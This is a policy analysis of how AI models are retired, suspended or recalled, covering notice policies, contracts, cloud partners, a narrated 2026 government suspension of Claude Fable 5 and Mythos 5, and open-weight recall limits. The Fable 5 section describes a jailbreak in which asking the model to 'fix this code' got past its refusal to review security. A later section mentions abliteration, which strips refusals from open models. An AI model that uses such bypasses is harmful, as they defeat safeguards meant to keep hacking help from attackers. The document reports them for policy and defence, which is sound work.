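Suppliers publish retirement policies so that business customers can plan. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has two for Bedrock, its service for running models from many developers. *Model lifecycle* covers models launched since 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers older ones. Google Cloud has a policy for Gemini models. The table gives the Google Cloud and Microsoft rules as they stood in May 2026 and the others as they stood in the autumn.

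| Service | Minimum notice | Guaranteed lifetime | Exception for safety or legal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | 60 days for publicly released models | No general minimum; each current model has a tentative "not sooner than" date, usually a year after release | None in the policy, but the contract allows suspension |
| OpenAI API | Six months; three for specialised versions; possibly two weeks for previews | None | Shorter notice for "safety or compliance concerns" |
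| Google Cloud, Gemini models | None; new access closes one month before retirement | No general minimum; "not before" dates for some models | None in the policy |
| Amazon Bedrock | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model | A "no sooner than" date for some newer models; 12 months for older ones | No general exception; GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days; 30 for previews | 18 months, or less for some developers' models | Emergency retirement for security or compliance problems |

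Companies have tended to give close to the minimum notice. Anthropic gave users of Claude Opus 3 about six months in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for every retirement it announced in 2026. Anthropic says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the remaining GPT-4o text versions from its API three months later, although its policy is to give six months' notice for generally available models. It did not cite safety as the reason for the shorter notice.

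Google has moved faster still on the Gemini API, the service it runs for developers outside Google Cloud. It released Gemini 4 Argon for general use on 13 October 2026, then announced on 1 December that it would send Argon's requests to another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from 15 December. Customers had two weeks' notice and about nine weeks' use of Argon. The disruption should be small, because the two models accept the same requests at the same standard prices, but Carbon may take longer over complex tasks and produce more output for customers to pay for.

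Even the shorter notice periods would be too long in an emergency. In the earlier worked example, suspension became the best option once the daily chance of disaster reached about 1 in 740. At that rate, leaving the model on would carry about an 8% chance of disaster over a 60-day notice period and about 22% over six months. A developer with evidence of such a risk needs the right to suspend the model without the usual notice.

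In less urgent cases, suppliers can close a model in stages, as they already do for ordinary retirements. Twelve months after a model launches, Microsoft stops new customers from adopting it, while existing customers can continue for another six months. On Bedrock, new customers can't adopt a model once its notice period begins, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. Closing a model to new customers first stops dependence from growing while current users prepare to leave, but it doesn't protect against a malicious user who already has an account.

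### Contracts that allow immediate suspension

The right to act without notice usually comes from the customer's contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that the company "may suspend Customer's access to any portion or all of the Services" if it reasonably believes that "there is a risk to or attack on any of the Services". Other grounds include a customer's breach of the usage rules, a legal prohibition, a material increase in the cost of providing the service, and the loss of a supplier that Anthropic needs.

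This list does not explicitly include danger to the public. A model that can help someone make a weapon may pose no risk to Anthropic's service, and most customers using it will have broken no rule. Anthropic could argue that misuse of a model is a risk to the service, but the wording is open to dispute. A government order fits the terms more easily because they cover services "prohibited by applicable law".

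An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* had broader wording, which allowed the company to suspend access "to prevent a security risk or other credible risk of harm or liability". The clause covered harm to third parties as well as to OpenAI, so the company could have relied on it to suspend access to a model that threatened people who had never used the model.

Neither contract gives customers much protection against a sudden suspension. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the cause is resolved, but it accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. Its general limits on liability also exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, and cap other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The older OpenAI terms had a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence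 and wilful misconduct.

A customer that pays low fees may therefore recover only a small part of a large loss. Suppose a company pays $50,000 a year for a model and loses $2 million in sales when the provider switches it off. Even if the company proved a breach that the suspension clause did not cover, the cap would limit its claim to $50,000, and the exclusion for lost profits might reduce the claim to nothing.

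Time is another obstacle. Anthropic's terms require the parties to try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before either begins arbitration. McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that Fable 5 was suspended for 19 days, so the model was back before a customer could have begun arbitration. The terms also let customers seek an urgent court order, but a court could hardly order a company to restore a service that a government had prohibited.

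A customer's most practical remedy is to leave, which Anthropic's standard terms allow at any time. Anthropic can also end the contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice, half the notice it promises before retiring a single model. Large customers may negotiate better terms, but a developer that promised one of them uninterrupted service could find it harder to switch off a dangerous model.

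### When a cloud partner runs the model

Many businesses access a model through a cloud provider they already use. The developer's power to switch off the model then depends on who operates the service. Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry, on a service called Claude Platform on AWS, and through one of two versions offered on Google Cloud. Amazon operates Claude on Bedrock, and Google operates the other Google Cloud version.

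On a partner-operated service, the weights must be on machines the partner runs. Anthropic's and Amazon's retirement policies don't cover who controls those copies or whether Anthropic could disable them remotely. If it couldn't, Anthropic would have to rely on the partner to stop answering requests.

Ordinary retirements already take effect at different times on different platforms. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* gave existing customers until 23 August, four months longer. This gap matters little for an old, weak model, but if a model were dangerous, an attacker who lost access through the developer could look for it on a partner's service.

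The company that contracts with a customer may not be the one that handles the customer's requests. Under terms that Anthropic (2024) wrote for customers using Claude through Google's cloud, the customer contracted with Anthropic, even if Google handled the requests. To suspend a model everywhere, a developer needs rights against its partners as well as its customers. AWS has openly accepted such an arrangement for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. On Bedrock, that model follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including the shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, and has no separate minimum lifetime.

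A published end date may not apply to every customer. OpenAI may let developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. On Bedrock, a customer can keep access to a retired model through a private arrangement with the model's developer. These options help businesses that need more time, but a developer withdrawing a model for safety reasons would have to find and end every arrangement.

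Responsibility for safeguards is also divided. ERP Today's *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up* describes how Google applies a customer's existing access rules, network controls and logging to Claude. These help a company control which of its staff and programs can use the model, but they don't replace a safety classifier. The classifier must be installed and updated separately, so a fix may reach a partner's service late. Fable 5 likewise returned to Anthropic's own products before it returned to the cloud platforms.

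Regional services also add delays. Microsoft moves customers to replacement models one region at a time, and a newer model may not yet be available in every region that used the old one. Microsoft can install the replacement during the move. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o from its standard service in March 2026, it added GPT-5.1 in all eight regions that had used them. A planned retirement leaves time for this work, but in a sudden withdrawal, a customer that must process data within one country might find that the only available substitute runs elsewhere.

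Government customers have fewer models to fall back on than commercial customers. Microsoft usually offers a single version of each model on its US government cloud, and when it replaces one, it runs the old and new versions side by side for 30 days. It doesn't offer preview models there. If the only version proved dangerous outside those 30 days, an agency would have to move to a different model or do without, while a commercial customer could often return to the previous version.

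### When the supplier's control is itself a risk

The Pentagon has treated a developer's control over its model as a danger. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a threat to the security of its systems.

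On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

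Taken by itself, the government's concern is reasonable. A military unit could lose a hosted model it relies on during an operation, possibly because the supplier withdrew it to win a dispute over how the military was using it. A supplier could also change the model's behaviour through an update, which would be harder to notice than a shutdown. Contract clauses that let the supplier suspend service on broad grounds do little to reassure such a customer.

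But every developer of a hosted model has this kind of control, including those the Pentagon has not designated. If control alone made a supplier unacceptable, the government could not buy hosted AI from anyone. Anthropic's case differed because the company and the Pentagon openly disagreed about use. The California ruling supports the view that this disagreement, more than the technology, led to the designation.

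A buyer can remove the supplier's control by running its own copy of the weights and deciding when to install updates. The buyer can then keep using the model after the developer withdraws it. But if the developer later finds that the model has a dangerous capability, or that it takes reckless actions in long tasks, it can warn the buyer but can't stop the copy. The buyer would also have to protect the weights from theft.

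A contract could try to separate the two concerns, for example by letting the supplier suspend a model for a documented safety fault but not over a lawful use it dislikes. Someone would still have to decide quickly which kind of case it was. That would have been difficult in Anthropic's dispute, because the company's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about safety.

The appeals ruling concerns one government's decision about one supplier, and it doesn't prevent Anthropic from withdrawing a model from other customers. But it may influence what developers build, because a company that wants military contracts now has a reason to give up some of its ability to switch a model off. That ability is the main safety advantage of a hosted model over an open-weight one.

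### How customers prepare for a switch-off

The Fable 5 suspension drew attention to a risk that retirement schedules don't cover. McCann reported that businesses in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region had no recourse during the 19 days, and quoted Alex Szabo, founder of TeakCharge, who advised buyers to "plan a second model into the contract". Few negotiated contracts are public, so it is hard to tell how many include such a term.

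A second model from the same developer is the easiest backup to add, since it usually accepts similar requests. It protects against a fault in one model but not against a dispute with the developer. A model from another company protects against both. If two suppliers' models were each unavailable for 19 days a year, at unrelated times, both would be unavailable together for about one day a year on average. The benefit shrinks if one event can stop both, such as a failure at the cloud provider that sells them to the customer or a government order covering several developers.

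Customers can rely on a backup only after testing it. OpenAI advises them to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. Customers also need to know where they are using a model. Anthropic lets them download a record of their use by model and by API key, which can reveal a forgotten program that still depends on an old version. OpenAI publishes scheduled shutdown dates in a form that software can check, which gives customers good warning of a planned retirement but not of an emergency shutdown.

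Continuity terms can cover the substitute as well as the original model. A hospital might ask for a named replacement that runs in the same region, guaranteed access to the previous version, written reasons for any suspension and a right to leave without penalty. It might also ask for extra time before a shutdown, but suppliers have reason to refuse. Microsoft does not extend retirement dates for anyone, and a developer could hardly agree in advance to keep running a model it came to believe was dangerous.

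Customers also need to plan for a model's return, because it may behave differently. When Fable 5 came back, its stricter classifier sent more coding requests to an older model. McCann also noted that standard enterprise seats included no allowance for Fable 5, so those customers had to enable paid usage credits to use it. A company that reconnected its software without checking could have found that its program still didn't work after the service returned.

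## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the safeguarded version on general sale, and Mythos 5 was the less restricted version for trusted partners. Three days after the release, a US government order led the company to switch both off for every customer. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

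| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials about a way past Fable 5's safeguards, by most accounts |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are off for everyone |
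| 14–16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 to return to selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to Anthropic's own products, with cloud platforms to follow |

### How Amazon got past the safeguards

Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find some jailbreaks. A public bug bounty had drawn about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, SC Media reported. Participants found no universal jailbreak but did find two that worked on particular, fairly simple tasks. Amazon's researchers found another bypass within days of the release.

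The most detailed public description of it comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read the researchers' paper after Anthropic showed it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and a repair reveals where the flaw was. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

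Anthropic also says the model once wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris mentions only test scripts. Both may be describing the same thing, because a script that checks whether a flaw has been fixed often works by trying to trigger it.

An attacker could in principle use the same request on someone else's software, compare the repaired version with the original, and work out what to attack. Moussouris regards the behaviour as ordinary defensive work and argues that nobody could remove it without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic's later fix partly supports her argument, since the new classifier blocks the technique but also interrupts routine coding more often.

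Accounts of how the finding reached the government conflict. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon notified Anthropic promptly. They write that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought up the bypass on an 11 June call about another subject with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Financial Times reported that Jassy spoke to officials on 12 June and raised broader concerns about advanced models. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

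It matters whether officials asked for the test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that they may have asked Amazon whether it could get any cyberattack information out of the model. The answer to that question is almost always yes, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

### Anthropic's test of other models

Anthropic said that weaker models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 were among those that identified the same vulnerabilities. All of the at least eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the report's one exploit demonstration.

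This account comes from Anthropic, whose models the government had suspended and which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, but neither has published a competing test. Amazon's main public comment after the dispute was AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, in which the cloud division said it was excited that Fable 5 was returning to its service.

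Moussouris offers some independent support. She said the researchers gave the same prompts to an Opus model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and she saw nothing in the results to justify export controls. However, she relied on Anthropic for access to the paper and did not report rerunning the experiment. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, but Moussouris wrote that the colleagues who signed with her had not yet read the paper. The letter therefore shows more about what defenders feared losing than about what the bypass could do.

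The Amazon researchers tested the bypass on flaws that weaker models could find, so it predictably gave no advantage on those flaws. It might still give one on harder code. Mowshowitz proposes testing this on real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. The testers would not be told where the flaw is. Some would attack the software through Fable 5 using the Amazon technique, and others would use the weaker models. If the first group did better, the bypass would have exposed something dangerous. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe an experiment of this kind.

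### The demand and the order

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the order arrived. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said officials called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and mentioned a national security threat without giving details. Another source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection.

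David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's version the next day, writing that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then issued the order "reluctantly", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Herrera and Nolan report that it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any user abroad, or any foreign national wherever they were, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

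Anthropic had shut down both models about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call and less than five hours after it received the letter. Almost half of the nine hours passed before Anthropic had an order to follow, so the decision to withdraw a hosted model can take as long as the shutdown.

### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to tell in real time which users were foreign nationals. IP addresses suggest where users are, so they could have helped block users abroad, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. It exempted lawful US residents, so Anthropic would also have needed to know users' immigration status. Asking for identity documents would have taken time and might not have been enough, because an ordinary US driving licence doesn't prove citizenship.

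Business accounts raised the same problem, because Anthropic could easily identify an American company but not which of its employees were typing the prompts. Mythos 5 had only a small group of approved customers, but they also employed foreigners, as did Anthropic. Each mistake could have brought criminal penalties, so even a few were harder to accept than they might be in a commercial dispute.

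Better identity checks might not have kept the models available. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that Amodei told Lutnick on a call that the order meant Anthropic could not make the model available, and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The report relies on people familiar with the call, but it is consistent with the earlier demand to take both models down. On this evidence, officials used a rule about nationality to shut the models down completely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the law they cited covers access to a hosted model.

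The order was also broad relative to the problem that prompted it. Amazon had found one way to get security help from Fable 5, and both models went offline as a result. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to send all coding requests to Opus 4.8 until it fixed the problem. Programmers would have lost a great deal, but other people could have kept using Fable 5 to write or to analyse documents.

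### The argument over a narrow jailbreak

Officials had good reasons to act before they knew everything. Anthropic had repeatedly described the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, and it relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep the public from using those skills. Amazon had now got past those safeguards, and as a partner that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, it had no obvious motive to exaggerate. One tester's results are also weak evidence of what a determined attacker could obtain through a bypass. Officials could lift the suspension if it proved unnecessary, but if they waited and the bypass proved serious, they could not undo an attack on a bank or a power grid.

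Anthropic's own publicity strengthened their case. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, as saying that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

Officials had also begun to distrust how Anthropic chose its partners. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. These concerns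 may explain why the order included Mythos 5, whose partners didn't need to bypass safeguards to get help with hacking.

Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the Amazon technique, but could not establish what evidence supported it. If true, this would have been a much stronger reason for haste. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak.

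Anthropic objected mainly that the government had set an impossible standard. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so hardly any developer could release a new model if one such discovery justified a recall. Anthropic had tried to limit the effect of narrow jailbreaks and make universal ones very hard to find, and it monitored use to catch any that succeeded. It had also kept customers' data for 30 days to help catch them, although doing so hurt its relations with customers.

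The company also objected to the procedure. The government had given it only verbal evidence. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks some export restrictions on advanced models may be justified, told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards.

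The administration and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how to measure the danger of a bypass. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. By this reasoning, a bypass is as dangerous as the model it works on. Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, which anyone could already get from GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz's experiment could have shown which measure was right for this technique.

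The government's argument justifies a short pause better than a long one. Anthropic pointed out as early as 12 June that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and government testers could have checked this quickly by running the prompts. After that, officials would have needed further evidence to justify keeping the models off for more than two weeks. Anthropic could also have made the dispute easier to resolve by suspending Fable 5 voluntarily. Mowshowitz, who denies that there was a jailbreak, still thinks the company should have taken the model down when asked and argued afterwards.

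Commerce gave its fullest public defence of the order in July, when Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler appeared before a House committee. Kessler attributed the order to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said that no such review was required. When lawmakers asked who had made the evaluation, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, as the part of the department responsible for such work.

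Anthropic reports that CAISI considered even the original safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with the order. CAISI could have believed this and still thought that even a small chance of someone bypassing the safeguards to use Mythos's abilities was unacceptable. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI recommended a suspension or what evidence it had on 12 June.

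The dispute was about whether one failure made Fable 5's safeguards inadequate and who had the authority to decide. Neither side claimed that the model had crossed a published capability threshold after release. Anthropic knew before launch how capable the underlying model was and had designed the safeguards accordingly. The case is therefore a poor test of if-then commitments, and it doesn't show how a developer would respond if its own tests uncovered a dangerous ability in a model already on sale.

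### The effects on users and staff

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but they had had access to it for less than four days. Opus 4.8 remained available, so most could go back to what they had been using the previous week. Withdrawing a model after a year, when customers had rebuilt their products around it, would probably do much more damage.

Some businesses had quickly come to depend on the new models. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, and it claimed that the harm from the suspension was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). This is the plaintiff's own description, and access returned eight days after it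 sued.

The order also interrupted safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, lost access while it was evaluating the models. The Next Web reported that Britain asked for an exemption and that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals on AI governance* (2026) notes that security teams in other allied countries also lost access.

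Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the two models for two weeks. Axios reported that many of Anthropic's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs, but did not say how many.

Reliable figures for the financial cost are also lacking. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Some of that cost may come from customers who stayed but arranged alternatives. The security expert Alex Stamos told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and installing open-weight models. Several European politicians called for AI systems that the US government could not switch off.

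### The staged return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order, but the first talks had stalled by 16 June. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick later in the month, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026).

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and government agencies to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic itself. Anthropic therefore no longer had to check users' nationality, only whether a customer was on the list. A list of approved organisations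 could not restore Fable 5, which was meant for the general public.

Fable 5 returned after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique. According to press accounts, officials insisted during the talks on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible, but the government accepted much less. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the model can still identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and that a filter for one known technique does nothing to stop undiscovered ones.

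Lutnick also relied on promises from Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also said it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and provide computing power for government research. These measures could help officials judge the next jailbreak faster, but most of them have little to do with whether Fable 5 was safer on 1 July than on 12 June.

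The order lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 was offline for about 19. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating over the foreign organisations that had used Mythos 5.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane observes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic expects people to find many more minor jailbreaks, and it has no published standard to help it predict which ones would lead to another shutdown.

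## What can be recalled once a model's weights are public

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran only on servers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have ended the company's own service but left every downloaded copy working.

### Why copies outlive a withdrawal

A model's weights are ordinary files, so anyone who downloads them can copy them, run them offline and pass them on without the developer knowing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's releases. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o with an earlier one, but it could not undo the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

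The files also change as they spread. To run a model on cheaper hardware, users compress it by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 141 billion weights takes up about 282 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but only about 70 at half a byte. Users also fine-tune models into new ones, or merge several related models by combining their weights. A merged model can inherit an ability from a model it isn't named after. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face were of models that had been through two or more rounds of such changes.

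People make some of these descendants to remove safeguards. One popular method, called abliteration, edits the weights so the model stops refusing requests. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 such models, up from about 600 in 2024.

Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, including 153.6 million in February. Qwen models were the basis for 69% of the new derivatives it tracked that month.

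These figures don't show how many people have a copy. Every request for a model's files counts as a download, so automated software tests inflate the total, but a company may also download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. The count of derivatives leaves out models that users compressed and uploaded again. A developer trying to recall its model therefore doesn't know how many copies exist or who has them.

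### Three attempted withdrawals

In early 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days the full model appeared online. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub applied it to a whole network of 403 linked repositories. The takedown was unusually broad, but it covered only one site, and such a notice can't stop people from exchanging files directly. In June two US senators still described the model as "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" in a letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). A month later Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for the public to download.

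Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. The team said it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic language, Android Authority reported. Several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 also drew attention to the model. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, described a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed the model must be toxic. OctoAI kept serving it and had another company, Vijil, run the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft had missed. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, while the model it was built on scored 89.46. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, but the scores don't suggest that the model was unusually harmful.

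People were still downloading WizardLM-2 more than two years after Microsoft deleted it. One re-uploaded copy, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, had 9,808 downloads in one month in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter passes requests to many hosting companies, and its *WizardLM-2 8x22B* listing shows that the last one serving the model stopped on 18 November 2026, 31 months after the deletion. Newer models had overtaken it by then, so falling demand is a likelier reason than the withdrawal.

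In the autumn of 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her. Google left Gemma available to developers and said it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool", VentureBeat reported.

Senator Marsha Blackburn replied in a second letter, which her office published as *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), that removing the model from AI Studio had contained nothing because developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She was right about those copies, but the removal did affect the users Google said it was worried about, people who might have typed a factual question into AI Studio and believed the answer. Blackburn also told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google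 could not have shut down copies it no longer held, and a legal duty to recall the model would not have changed that.

### What a developer can still do

**Removing the files from public sites** stops casual users, but the site must also find copies that other people have uploaded, compressed or renamed. Casper and colleagues describe methods for identifying related models by comparing their weights. These could help a site find models derived from the withdrawn one, although Hugging Face already struggles to identify models that break its rules.

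A developer can try to change or revoke a model's licence, but the result depends on the original terms. The re-uploaded copy of WizardLM-2 carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably permits recipients to use the model and pass it on. Meta had given LLaMA only to approved researchers, so it could object when others shared it. Licences with rules on acceptable use have been replacing unrestricted ones, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Such rules can give a developer grounds to act against a user who breaks them, but not necessarily against others. A changed licence mainly influences companies that care about legal risk, which are rarely the users that worry a developer most.

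**Hosting companies can be asked to stop serving the model.** Large models need expensive hardware, so many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them. A few hosts can therefore cut off many users. They don't have to agree, as OctoAI's decision shows, though they might be more willing to cooperate over a weapons risk than over a missed toxicity test. The step matters less for small models, which people can run on their own computers. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

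**Developers can warn defenders.** If a model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, its developer can tell the people who maintain the affected software. Suppliers of synthetic DNA, if warned, could tighten their checks on orders. A warning works even against attackers the developer can't identify, because it makes the attack harder without having to limit access to the model. Attackers would also learn from a public warning which model to download, so the developer may want to warn defenders privately first.

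Developers can release a safer successor to draw users away from the old model. Users of hosted models switch quickly when something better appears. Meta's share of the open-model text processed through OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, counting only the ten most used models each month. Yet 11% of new derivatives in February 2026 were still based on Meta's models. A successor can attract most ordinary users without deterring someone who wants the old model because of its fault.

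| Step | Whom it mainly reaches | Who can ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the files | Casual and future downloaders | Anyone with a copy or a link to one |
| Change the licence | Companies with legal departments | Holders of irrevocable licences; people who disregard licences |
| Stop hosted service | People without suitable hardware | People who run their own copy; customers of hosts that refuse |
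| Warn defenders | Likely targets and their suppliers | Attackers whose targets can't fix the weakness |
| Release a successor | Users who want the best available model | Users who want the old behaviour |

These steps can reduce use far more than they reduce misuse. Suppose a large model has 100,000 users, and 90% of them go through hosting companies. Only 20 of its 100 malicious users do, because hosts keep records. If every host stopped serving the model, total use would fall by 90% but malicious use by at most 20%. Malicious use would fall by less if some of those 20 people obtained their own copies.

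### Testing for the worst case before release

Because a developer can do so little after publishing a model's weights, it needs stronger evidence of safety beforehand. In the earlier worked example, a flaw caused an expected loss of $1 million a day. If the developer of a hosted model finds the flaw and switches the model off after 60 days, the expected loss is $60 million. With public weights, the expected loss is about $500 million if the developer's efforts halve the daily loss from day 60 and people keep using the model for 31 months, as they did with WizardLM-2. If both forms of release bring the same benefits, the developer of the open model can accept only about an eighth as high a probability of such a flaw as the developer of the hosted model can.

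Testing an open-weight model as it stands isn't enough, since users can train it further. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards success, to produce versions specialised in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text.

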